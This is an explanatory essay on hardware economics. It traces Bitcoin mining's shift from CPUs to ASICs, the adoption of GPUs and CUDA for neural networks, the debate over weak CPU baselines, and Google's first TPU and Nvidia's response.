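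This calculation is almost ideal for special-purpose hardware. The attempts are independent and all follow the same steps, and the chip needs hardly any data from memory. The calculation has three of Thompson and Spanuth's four properties, lacking only the tolerance of low precision, since a single wrong bit changes the result. The core of a mining program is a loop of a few lines, so there was almost no software to rewrite. Bitcoin's rules also fix the function, so a chip designed for it remains usable as long as the rules stay the same.

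Bitcoin miners went from CPUs to ASICs in four years. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) gives the dates, speeds and most of the prices used in the following table. The CPU's energy and price figures are based on Intel's 130-watt rating and $999 list price. A gigahash is a billion hashes, and a nanojoule is a billionth of a joule.

| Hardware | When miners first used this kind | Gigahashes per second | Nanojoules per hash | Price per gigahash per second |
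|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: Intel Core i7-990X | January 2009 | 0.033 | about 4,000 | $30,000 |
| GPU: AMD Radeon 7970 | September 2010 | 0.675 | about 300 | $670 |
| FPGA: board with four chips | June 2011 | 0.86 | 45 | $1,230 |
| Early ASIC: Avalon, 110 nanometres | January 2013 | 66 | 9 | $20 |
| Later ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nanometres | mid-2015 | 13,500 | 0.1 | $0.16 |

(The CPU and GPU are powerful examples of their kind, and both went on sale after miners had begun using that kind of chip.)

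Miners adopted GPUs before FPGAs because GPUs were easy to get and use. A hobbyist could buy them from an online shop, download a free mining program and plug five of them into a cheap motherboard. Programming an FPGA took training that few hobbyists had. The main problem with GPUs was electricity. Each one could draw 300 watts, so successful miners moved into warehouses with good ventilation and cheap industrial power.

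FPGAs saved money only over a longer period. The board in the table cost almost twice as much as the GPU for the same hash rate but used less than a sixth of the energy. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy savings cover the higher price after about 15 months, which agrees with Taylor's estimate of one to two years. FPGAs would eventually have replaced GPUs, but ASICs arrived after only about a year and a half.

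*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how Bitcoin enthusiasts paid for the first mining ASICs themselves. In June 2012 Butterfly Labs, an American company that already sold FPGA miners, took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day. ASICMiner, which three founders in China set up the following month, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. It had working chips by the end of the year and was mining with them by mid-February 2013.

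These sums are far below the $30 million in the model. The masks (the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon) for Butterfly Labs' 65-nanometre chip cost about $500,000, one sixtieth as much. At that design cost, a special chip that is 10 times faster would pay off at about 2,800 units, even with CPUs improving by 48% a year. The first 300 machines from Avalon, another Chinese company, contained 90,000 chips. Engineers' wages would raise the threshold, but 90,000 is more than 30 times 2,800. Thompson and Spanuth therefore believe that Bitcoin miners would probably have adopted special chips even if CPUs had never slowed down.

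Once the first chips had proved there was a market, investors paid for more expensive designs. Miners had 55-nanometre ASICs by the middle of 2013 and 28-nanometre ones by October. In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) expect other large computations to develop in the same way. As the cost of running a computation grows, the same percentage saving is worth more and can justify a higher design cost. On this view, a company doesn't have to risk $30 million on its first special-purpose chip, because an old manufacturing process may give it most of the gain.

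The model doesn't include competition among miners. Bitcoin pays out the same number of coins each day however many machines are working, so each new machine reduces the income of all the others. The network grew from about 7 million hashes a second in 2009 to 575 million gigahashes a second in November 2015, according to Magaki and colleagues. At the average rate of growth that Taylor calculates, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and 81% in its first six, so a late delivery could cost the buyer most of a machine's income. Butterfly Labs planned to ship in November 2012, but its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, and the company needed nearly a year to fill its orders.

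Miners stopped using GPUs because the new ASICs increased the total hash rate so much that a GPU no longer earned enough to pay for its electricity, even though GPUs were still improving and easy to buy. FPGAs soon became unprofitable for the same reason, followed by the early ASICs.

A newer manufacturing process did not always make a chip more competitive. BitFury's carefully designed 55-nanometre chip used less energy per hash than the first 28-nanometre chips from HashFast and CoinTerra, and its competition helped drive both companies out of business. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to build a Bitcoin ASIC by 2017, but only two publicly known companies were still competing with the most advanced chips.

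### The cycle that favoured CPUs

Bitcoin miners could pay for their own chips, but most computer users have relied on improvements that other users paid for. Thompson and Spanuth describe the CPU as a general purpose technology, a term from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology is useful in many industries, and its early buyers fund improvements that attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next improvement.

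For CPUs this cycle began in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for special calculator chips and Intel decided to make a general processor and program it to act as a calculator. That processor, the 4004 of 1971, was the first general-purpose processor on a single commercial chip. By one estimate that Thompson and Spanuth cite, processor performance rose about 400,000-fold over the next 45 years. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories between 2008 and 2017. A company making chips for one application could hardly match that spending, and anyone who stayed with CPUs got the performance gains without having to rewrite software.

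Electric motors developed differently from CPUs. Around 1917, Hamilton Beach sold, for $11.50, a universal home motor that could drive a sewing machine or other household equipment. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. A single type of motor might have become standard in every home, but powerful motors did not become cheap fast enough to justify putting one in a small fan, so manufacturers fitted each appliance with a motor of the right size. Thompson and Spanuth think that the rate of improvement per dollar is the main difference between the two technologies, and that CPUs are now becoming more like motors.

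They argue that the cycle can also run backwards. If CPUs improve slowly, people replace them less often. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were keeping a PC for five to six years instead of four. Some users also switch to special-purpose chips, which reduces the revenue available to develop the next CPUs. In about ten years, Intel's spending on research and factories grew from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%, and the company began to introduce new manufacturing processes every three years instead of every two. More users leave as CPU improvement slows further.

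Thompson and Spanuth expect this to divide computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Users with suitable calculations and enough demand will have their own rapidly improving chips. Others will stay on CPUs because their calculations gain little from special hardware or because they are too small a group to justify a chip. Climate modellers, for example, could in theory benefit from a special chip, but there are few of them and they mostly use ordinary processors. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to justify a design but have no practical way to order them jointly. Cloud companies can help by paying for the chip and renting it out. Ceze, Hill and Wenisch (2016), in *Arch2030*, likewise expected cloud companies to make these investments, because they have a huge amount of work of their own and can also spread the cost over their customers.

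The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence that it reinforces itself. Physical limits on transistors would have slowed CPUs even if no customers had left, and people may have kept their PCs longer because they were doing more on their phones. CPUs and special chips often come from the same factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes CPUs for AMD and GPUs for Nvidia, so money from GPU sales helps pay for better transistors in CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth thought this effect would be small because special chips often use older processes. The first Bitcoin ASICs did, but later ones used the most advanced process available, as the leading AI chips do.

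### Whether accelerators become general again

Accelerator makers also have a reason to widen their market. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) argues that accelerators tend to become more general from one generation to the next, and that GPUs are the only kind to have succeeded in supercomputing in recent years. The paper attributes the success of GPUs mainly to high memory bandwidth, which helps many scientific programs and which some CPUs now offer too.

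One economic argument against special-purpose units in supercomputers is that they often stand idle. A smartphone can justify many units that work only occasionally, because the chip is a small part of the phone's price and saving battery power is worth a lot. In a supercomputer, the processors account for more than half of the purchase price. Since transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, a unit that few programs use wastes money, so designers make it useful to more programs or leave it out. It is also hard to keep many different kinds of units busy at once when a program runs across thousands of machines.

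Thompson and Spanuth accept that GPUs have served a broad range of applications, but they expect later chips to be narrower. In their model, when CPUs improve slowly, a chip needs far fewer buyers to pay for itself, so its maker has less need to attract users with other kinds of work. This argument depends on design costs staying low enough for a small market. According to *Arch2030*, special hardware had succeeded commercially by 2016 only in enormous markets such as video games and mobile video, even though it could use as little as a ten-thousandth of the energy per operation. *21st Century Computer Architecture*, a 2012 white paper by computer researchers, had estimated that energy efficiency could improve 100-fold, but noted that nobody knew how to achieve this cheaply for broad classes of programs.

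Which tendency wins probably depends on the buyer. A supercomputer centre runs programs for many scientists and can't fill its machines with chips that help only a few of them. A Bitcoin miner runs one function that never changes, and successive mining ASICs became about a hundred times as efficient without becoming any more general. Neural networks fall between these cases, because a few companies run them in enormous quantities but researchers keep changing their design. Google made its TPU more general in the second version, when it added support for training.

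## How neural networks moved from CPUs to GPUs

Bitcoin miners funded custom chips within four years, but neural networks in the 2000s had few users and earned little money. Several companies had built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but none had found a large market. Between 2004 and 2012, researchers instead adopted GPUs, which were designed for computer games.

### Why a layer suits a graphics chip

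A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. If a layer has n inputs and m neurons, its weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. The output of the whole layer is

y = f(W × x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, b holds one constant per neuron and f is the simple function. To process many examples at once, the program sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the main work becomes the matrix product W × X. Training adds two more products of the same kind, one to carry the error back through the layer and one to calculate how each weight should change.

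Processing examples in batches also reduces memory traffic, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every example in the batch. With only one example, the chip uses each weight once, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

Three-dimensional graphics, like neural networks, consist largely of multiplications and additions. As the Intel researchers Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), a GPU can process each pixel independently. Only the whole frame has to be ready on time, so a GPU that is waiting for data for one pixel can work on another. The entries of the matrix product WX are just as independent, because each needs only one row of W and one column of X.

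### Neural networks as graphics commands

Before 2007, programmers could run a calculation on a GPU only by turning it into graphics operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). To multiply two matrices, a programmer stored them as images and told the GPU to draw a rectangle the size of the result. A small colouring program then calculated one entry of the product for each pixel. Such programs were hard to write and debug, and *Neural network implementation using cuda and openmp* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008) notes that programmers first had to master special graphics languages.

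*GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004) used this approach to speed up a text-detection system. Oh and Jung collected many inputs so that the GPU could replace a long series of small calculations with one matrix operation. In preliminary tests on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a graphics card for gamers, the system ran about 20 times as fast as it did without the GPU.

*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2005 paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard at Microsoft, reported a smaller gain. Their two-layer network trained and ran just over three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 CPU. They thought special hardware for machine learning usually ended in "disaster" because it was expensive, soon became obsolete and had poor software. GPUs were an attractive alternative because every PC already had one. Microsoft's patent application on the idea, *System and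 method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, dates from December 2003.

In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard, also at Microsoft, ran convolutional networks on a GPU. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as their original CPU program. But they also made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast by rearranging the calculation into matrix products, so most of the speedup didn't require a GPU.

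### CUDA

Ian Buck, one of the three inventors on the Microsoft patent application, led the development of the language Brook while he was a doctoral student at Stanford University. Brook translated general calculations into graphics commands. He then joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 with a new GPU, the GeForce 8800 GTX. Nvidia released the first public version of CUDA in 2007.

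CUDA let programmers write for the GPU in a slightly extended version of C, a common programming language. The new chip also removed some limits of earlier graphics hardware. A program could write its results anywhere in memory, and groups of calculations could share data through a small, fast memory on the chip. Nvidia supplied a library for matrix multiplication, so many users didn't need to write their own.

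Nvidia aimed CUDA more at scientific computing, finance and oil exploration than at neural networks. It supported CUDA on its ordinary gaming cards, so a student with a gaming PC could start using it at no extra cost.

### From several weeks to one day

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported the first large gains from using GPUs for deep networks. They worked with restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data and can be stacked to make deeper ones. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280 GPU, which has 240 small cores, with a dual-core 3.16 gigahertz CPU running the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries.

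Copying data between the computer's main memory and the GPU was slow, so the researchers kept all the weights on the GPU throughout training and sent the examples in large groups. The table gives the time for a million training examples.

| Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 times |
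| 36.9 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 times |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 times |

The speedup was only about tenfold for networks in which each neuron was connected to a small patch of the image, because these need many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. This still cut the time to train a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters from several weeks to around a day. Earlier networks of this type listed by Raina and colleagues had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

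Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of GPU to test whether a plain network, trained with a method from the 1980s, could do well if it was large enough. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They kept distorting the training images slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same one twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

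Training this network took 114.5 hours. The GPU ran the network's main calculations about 40 times as fast as a CPU, so the same training would have taken around six months without it. The computer had a quad-core Intel CPU at 2.66 gigahertz, but the paper compares the GPU only with "standard microprocessors" and does not describe the CPU program in detail.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million photographs, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so its designers split it in half and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

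The winning ImageNet entry averaged the results of several convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Its five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Such networks had won smaller contests before, including several for Cireşan's group in 2011, but the margin at ImageNet convinced many more researchers. Within two years almost all the entrants were using GPUs.

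Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not measure how much faster their GPUs were than a CPU, but we can estimate it roughly. AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one photograph, and about three times as many to train on it. Their 90 passes through the photographs therefore took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an Intel Core i7-960, a quad-core CPU, multiplied matrices at 94 billion operations a second. At that rate, it would have taken about two months to train AlexNet. Ten or eleven such CPUs could have matched the two GPUs, but only if splitting the work among them lost no speed.

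### Google's 16,000 CPU cores

A team at Google used 1,000 machines to train a network on unlabeled still images from YouTube videos (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*). One neuron learned to respond to human faces, and others to cats and human bodies. A Stanford team repeated the experiment with a very similar network on three machines full of gaming graphics cards (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Andrew Ng worked on both projects, and one member of the Stanford team was from Nvidia.

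| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 Nvidia GTX 680 GPUs |
| Training images | 10 million | 10 million |
| Parameters | about 1 billion | about 1.8 billion |
| Training time | three days | a couple of days |
| Accuracy of the best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no face" | 64.8% | 64.7% |
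| Cost of the hardware | about $1 million | about $20,000 |

The GPU system cost about one fiftieth as much, but each GPU was not necessarily as fast as 1,300 CPU cores. If Google's cores had multiplied matrices as fast as those of the Core i7, together they would have done about 376 trillion operations a second, almost 40 times the roughly 10 trillion that the 12 GPUs did. Google's cores may have been slower, and the training schedules were different, but a gap this large suggests that Google's system used only a small part of its capacity.

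Communication between machines was probably a major reason. Google ran several copies of the neural network, each divided among 169 machines, and the copies exchanged updates through central servers. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending 250 million parameters over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to calculate the parameter changes from one image. They bought InfiniBand, which is much faster than Ethernet, and needed to connect only three machines.

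They also changed the neural network to suit the GPU. Their first program reached 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of over a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, with every neuron in a block taking input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second. It is an early example of what the researcher Sara Hooker later called the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available hardware.

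The experiment also cost Google less than the price of the machines, because Google could use them for other work afterwards. If they lasted three years, three days' use of $1 million of hardware cost about $2,700, plus electricity and staff. A university without such a cluster would have had to pay the full $1 million. Coates and colleagues thought computing on this scale was probably out of reach for most researchers in the field.

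Cheaper computing did not guarantee better results. A network with 11 billion parameters took about three days to train on all 16 machines, which had 64 GPUs in total. The neuron in it that best detected faces was 86.5% accurate, slightly less than the best one in the smaller network.

### Weak CPU baselines

Lee and colleagues argued that many published speed-ups came from comparing carefully tuned GPU programs with poorly tuned CPU programs, or a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU. They tuned 14 common calculations for both an Nvidia GTX 280 GPU and a Core i7-960 CPU. The GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average, and the CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics calculation. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, the two calculations that matter most in neural networks. These figures leave out the time for moving data to the GPU, which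 would have reduced the GPU's advantage.

Intel sold CPUs and so had an interest in this result, but other researchers found the same problem. *GPU Computing II* (Feldman, 2010) discusses Intel's paper alongside one by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who tested three scientific calculations and found that two well-tuned quad-core CPUs roughly matched one or two GPUs. Catanzaro's *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* directly measures how much the baseline matters. For a different machine-learning method, the GPU program was 81 to 138 times as fast as LIBSVM, a popular CPU program, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as the CPU program written for the same study.

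In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb objected that Intel had compared a recent CPU with an obsolete two-year-old GPU, the GTX 280. This objection mattered to someone choosing a chip in 2010, but it is less relevant to the earlier speed-ups for neural networks, since both Raina's and Cireşan's groups had used the same GPU.

The largest speed-ups reported by Raina's group still look too high, even though the group used a well-tuned CPU library. Between the second and third rows of their table, the number of weights grows 8.8-fold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time grows 31-fold. Something other than arithmetic must have slowed the CPU down. If the CPU had kept its earlier speed per weight, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast on the two largest networks instead of about 70. The chips' peak speeds support the lower figure,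 because the GPU could do at most about 18 times as many operations a second as this dual-core CPU. A quad-core CPU would have halved that ratio.

Less information is available about Cireşan's factor of 40. The paper estimates that vector instructions, which apply one operation to four numbers at once, could make a CPU program at most four times as fast. It also describes dividing the work among several cores as difficult. If the CPU program used one core and no vector instructions, better programming could have removed much of the GPU's advantage.

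A fair estimate is therefore that GPUs in 2010 ran neural networks about three or four times as fast as a good new CPU with expertly written software, and perhaps 10 to 20 times as fast as the older CPUs in many laboratories. Larger figures were poor measurements of the chips, but they partly reflected what researchers gained in practice. A researcher who replaced a CPU program that took several weeks with a GPU program that took a day still saved that time, even if an Intel engineer could have made the CPU program much faster.

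### Why researchers switched

The most important reason neural networks moved to GPUs was that gamers had already paid to develop the chips. If 5,000 researchers had shared the $30 million design cost from Thompson and Spanuth's model, each would have paid $6,000 before manufacturing began, whereas a GTX 580 cost about $500. Gamers also paid for the development of a better GPU every year or two, so researchers did not face the obsolescence that had ruined Lisp machines.

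CUDA's contribution is harder to isolate because it arrived together with better chips. Researchers had already shown that GPUs could run neural networks, but few others used them this way while it meant writing the calculations as graphics operations. The brands that buyers chose are further evidence that software mattered. Bitcoin miners needed only one short program, and they mostly bought AMD's GPUs, which were better at the operations in SHA-256. Neural networks use many different operations, and researchers kept changing them. These researchers mostly chose Nvidia, which had better tools and libraries, and their reliance on CUDA still makes it expensive to leave Nvidia.

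The slowdown in CPUs also helped the move to GPUs, and Raina and colleagues gave it as a reason for their work. Each update in their training method depended on the one before, so the extra cores on newer CPUs were little help to them. A GPU, however, could divide up the work inside each update.

The slowdown in CPU improvement was probably not decisive. Microsoft's engineers were already working on GPUs in 2003, when Intel was still raising clock speeds. If CPUs had kept improving at their earlier rate of 52% a year, they would have needed a little over three years to make up a fourfold difference. But GPUs were improving too, and Nvidia's GTX 680 of 2012 multiplied matrices about three times as fast as its GTX 280 of 2008. CPUs would still have been behind, although a smaller GPU lead would have persuaded fewer people to rewrite their programs.

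Cost and convenience explain most of the move from CPUs to GPUs. No CPU shortage forced the change. Anyone could buy CPUs at normal prices, and researchers did not go back to them later. Large CPU clusters also worked, and Google's engineers trained one speech-recognition model on a cluster in less than a tenth of the time it took on a single GPU. But most researchers lacked the money for a cluster and the software to run it. With a GPU, they could run a serious experiment on a desktop computer without asking for time on a shared machine. GPUs were good enough despite having little memory. Gaming cards also had no protection against memory errors, but neural networks tolerate small errors.

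### How Nvidia redesigned the GPU for AI

The GPUs that trained AlexNet had no circuits specifically for neural networks. Nvidia adapted its software first, releasing cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, in 2014. Its 2016 P100 GPU could do 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

The Tensor Cores in the next generation, Volta, were a larger change. Each one multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third in every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary GPU core does one of each, so a Tensor Core spreads the energy for fetching and interpreting instructions over much more arithmetic. Volta's Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit numbers but can add the products in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up over thousands of additions.

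Using 16-bit numbers also saves chip area, because the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 16-bit one has 11, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about a fifth of the area. Using 16-bit numbers also halves the data the chip must read from memory.

Training in 16-bit arithmetic is difficult because some of the changes to the weights can be too small for the standard format, which rounds anything much below 0.00000006 to zero. Programmers avoid this by multiplying the error by a large constant before they calculate the changes, then dividing the changes by the same constant. Google developed another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers but has only eight significant bits. Nvidia added it to its GPUs in 2020. Nvidia's Hopper generation of 2022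 introduced 8-bit arithmetic for training, and Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic. Four bits can represent at most 16 different values, so each small block of numbers has its own scale factor.

These changes have made the newest GPUs less useful for some of the scientific work that CUDA was meant to attract. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 can do about 37 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but the B300 of 2025, which uses more of its area for 4-bit arithmetic, can do only about 1.3 trillion. That is about a quarter of the speed of the P100 from nine years earlier.

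## Why Google built its own AI chip

While Nvidia was adapting its GPUs to neural networks, Google designed a chip for its own data centres. Its engineers had discussed using GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs since 2006, but at first only a few of the company's programs could have used them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) says they concluded that "it's hard to improve on free", because those programs could run on CPUs that would otherwise have stood idle.

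In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising their speech, it would have to double its data centres. It therefore bought ordinary GPUs for training and started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The chip, the first TPU, was running in Google's data centres 15 months later.

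### A problem of cost

Google could have bought enough CPUs for voice search, but at a very high price. Voice search is free to use, and The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google's Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) points out that doubling the number of data centres would not have doubled the number of advertisers paying for them.

The slowdown in CPU improvement made the problem worse. It now took about nine years for the same money to buy twice as much computing, compared with less than two at the peak of Moore's law. Google could have bought GPUs for inference too, since they were available and improving quickly, but it thought it could do the same work much more cheaply with its own chip.

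Google began the project with FPGAs but gave them up because they were slower than GPUs. Microsoft put FPGAs in its data centres at about the same time, partly because it could reuse them for search, compression and networking. Microsoft's FPGAs each had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 megahertz, while the TPU had 65,536 simpler ones at 700 megahertz. Programmers had to write long programs in a hardware-design language to get the best speed from the FPGA, while TPU users wrote short ones in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks.

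Google was in a good position to design a chip because it was also the customer. It knew which programs the chip would run and had enough of this work to spread the design cost over many chips. It still gave the team few engineers and a restricted budget, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. To meet the deadline, the engineers left out many energy-saving features and the circuits for skipping multiplications by zero.

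### How the first TPU works

The first TPU is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. The server's CPU sends it instructions, of which there are only about a dozen. To run one layer of a neural network, the TPU goes through these steps:

1. It copies the inputs from the server's memory into a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip.
2. It reads the layer's weights from its own 8-gigabyte memory and loads them into a grid of multipliers.
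3. The grid multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the products.
4. Another unit applies the layer's simple function to each sum.
5. The results go back into the buffer as inputs for the next layer, or to the server if this was the last one.

The grid has 256 rows and 256 columns of cells, and each cell holds one weight. A column contains the weights of one neuron. Each input enters a row from the left and moves one cell to the right in every clock cycle. The cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The sum that leaves the bottom of a column is

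w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆

which is the neuron's total before the simple function. Each row starts one cycle after the row above it, so that every input meets the right sum. Engineers call this design a systolic array, after the regular beat of the heart.

The chip reads each input from the buffer once and uses it 256 times, so the grid needs only 256 new inputs per cycle for its 65,536 multiplications. This saves a lot of energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

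Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The cells can be small because they multiply 8-bit integers. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them takes 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. Programmers therefore have to convert a trained model's weights to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization.

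The TPU also lacks most of what makes a CPU fast at general work. It has no caches (memories that automatically keep recently used data close by), doesn't predict branches and doesn't switch between programs. Control circuits take up only 2% of its area. Leaving these features out also makes its timing predictable, which helps when a user is waiting for an answer.

### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and Young's team compared the TPU with two chips that Google was using in 2015, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card. They ran six Google applications, which represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference. Two were fully connected networks, which made up 61% of all its inference. Two were LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences such as speech, which made up 29%. The other two were convolutional networks, which most chip researchers were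 studying but which made up only 5%.

| Application | GPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM 0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional 0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

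The GPU did poorly because of limits on response time. GPUs work best on large batches, but users have to wait for a batch to fill and run. The developers of the first application wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. At about that limit, the GPU reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, the CPU 42% and the TPU 80%.

The TPU's own weakness was its memory. Its grid could do 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, but its memory supplied only 34 billion weights a second, so the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times to keep the grid busy. The first application processed examples in batches of 200, so it used each weight only 200 times. That limited it to about 13.6 trillion operations a second, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, or 13% of the peak. They calculated that the K80's type of memory would have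 made the TPU about three times as fast.

Google did not publish the prices it paid, so the paper uses speed per watt as a substitute for speed per dollar. Counting the whole server's power, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU. Excluding the host server's power raises those ranges to 41 to 83 times and 25 to 29 times. Google used the higher figures to justify the project, but the lower ones are fairer to someone who also has to buy the servers, because a TPU cannot run without one.

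Even the first method probably overstates the TPU's advantage. It used floating-point results for the CPU on all six applications, although 8-bit code made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast on the one network Google had written such code for. The same gain on all six would reduce the 41–83 range to 12–24. The TPU also saved little power when it was less busy. At 10% load, it still used 88% of its full power on one convolutional network, compared with 56% for the CPU. Servers are rarely busy all the time, so this difference affects the electricity bill. The TPU would still have a large advantage after both corrections.

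### Nvidia's reply

By the time Google published these results, Nvidia had a much better inference chip. The K80 had gone on sale in November 2014, but its Kepler architecture was two generations behind Nvidia's latest. Ian Buck of Nvidia told The Next Platform, in *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, that the company had designed Kepler in 2009. Google had ruled out the generation in between because it lacked the protection against memory errors Google required.

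Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with a comparison that put the new P40 ahead of the TPU, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*. The P40's peak 8-bit speed was 47 trillion operations a second, about half the TPU's, but it had roughly ten times the memory bandwidth, which mattered more for most of Google's applications. However, Nvidia rated the P40 at 250 watts and Google rated the TPU at 75, so even if the P40 had been twice as fast in practice, it would have done less work per watt.

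Jouppi and Young's team had already noted in their paper that the P40 was not available in early 2015 and that they couldn't know how much of its peak speed it would reach within Google's time limits. This is a good defence of the original decision, since Google could only choose among the chips of the time, but a weaker argument about the future. In about two years the TPU's advantage over Nvidia in peak speed had shrunk from 33-fold to twofold, so Google had to keep designing new chips to stay ahead.

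Huang had already played down the TPU in 2016, shortly after Google revealed it. He stressed that it could only do inference and that many companies would not build their own chip. "For companies that want to build their own inferencing chips, that's no problem," he said, according to CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google's AI chip*. Google's second TPU, revealed in May 2017, could also train models. Google later began selling TPUs to other AI companies.

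### What Google learned

*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) explains how experience changed Google's designs. One lesson is that the parts of a chip improve at different rates. Between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes, the energy needed to use on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, according to the reader's notes in *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). For off-chip memory, it fell by a factor of 6.3 because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Google had already switched to HBM in the second TPU, which raised memory bandwidth from 34 to 700 gigabytes a second.

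Developers first told the chip team that they could accept a 1% loss of quality from 8-bit integers, but they later changed their minds. Converting new models to 8-bit integers also delayed their release. Jouppi and colleagues concluded that an inference chip may offer 8-bit integers but should not require them. The inference version of the fourth TPU therefore also supports bfloat16, the 16-bit floating-point format used for training, so a newly trained model can run on it without conversion.

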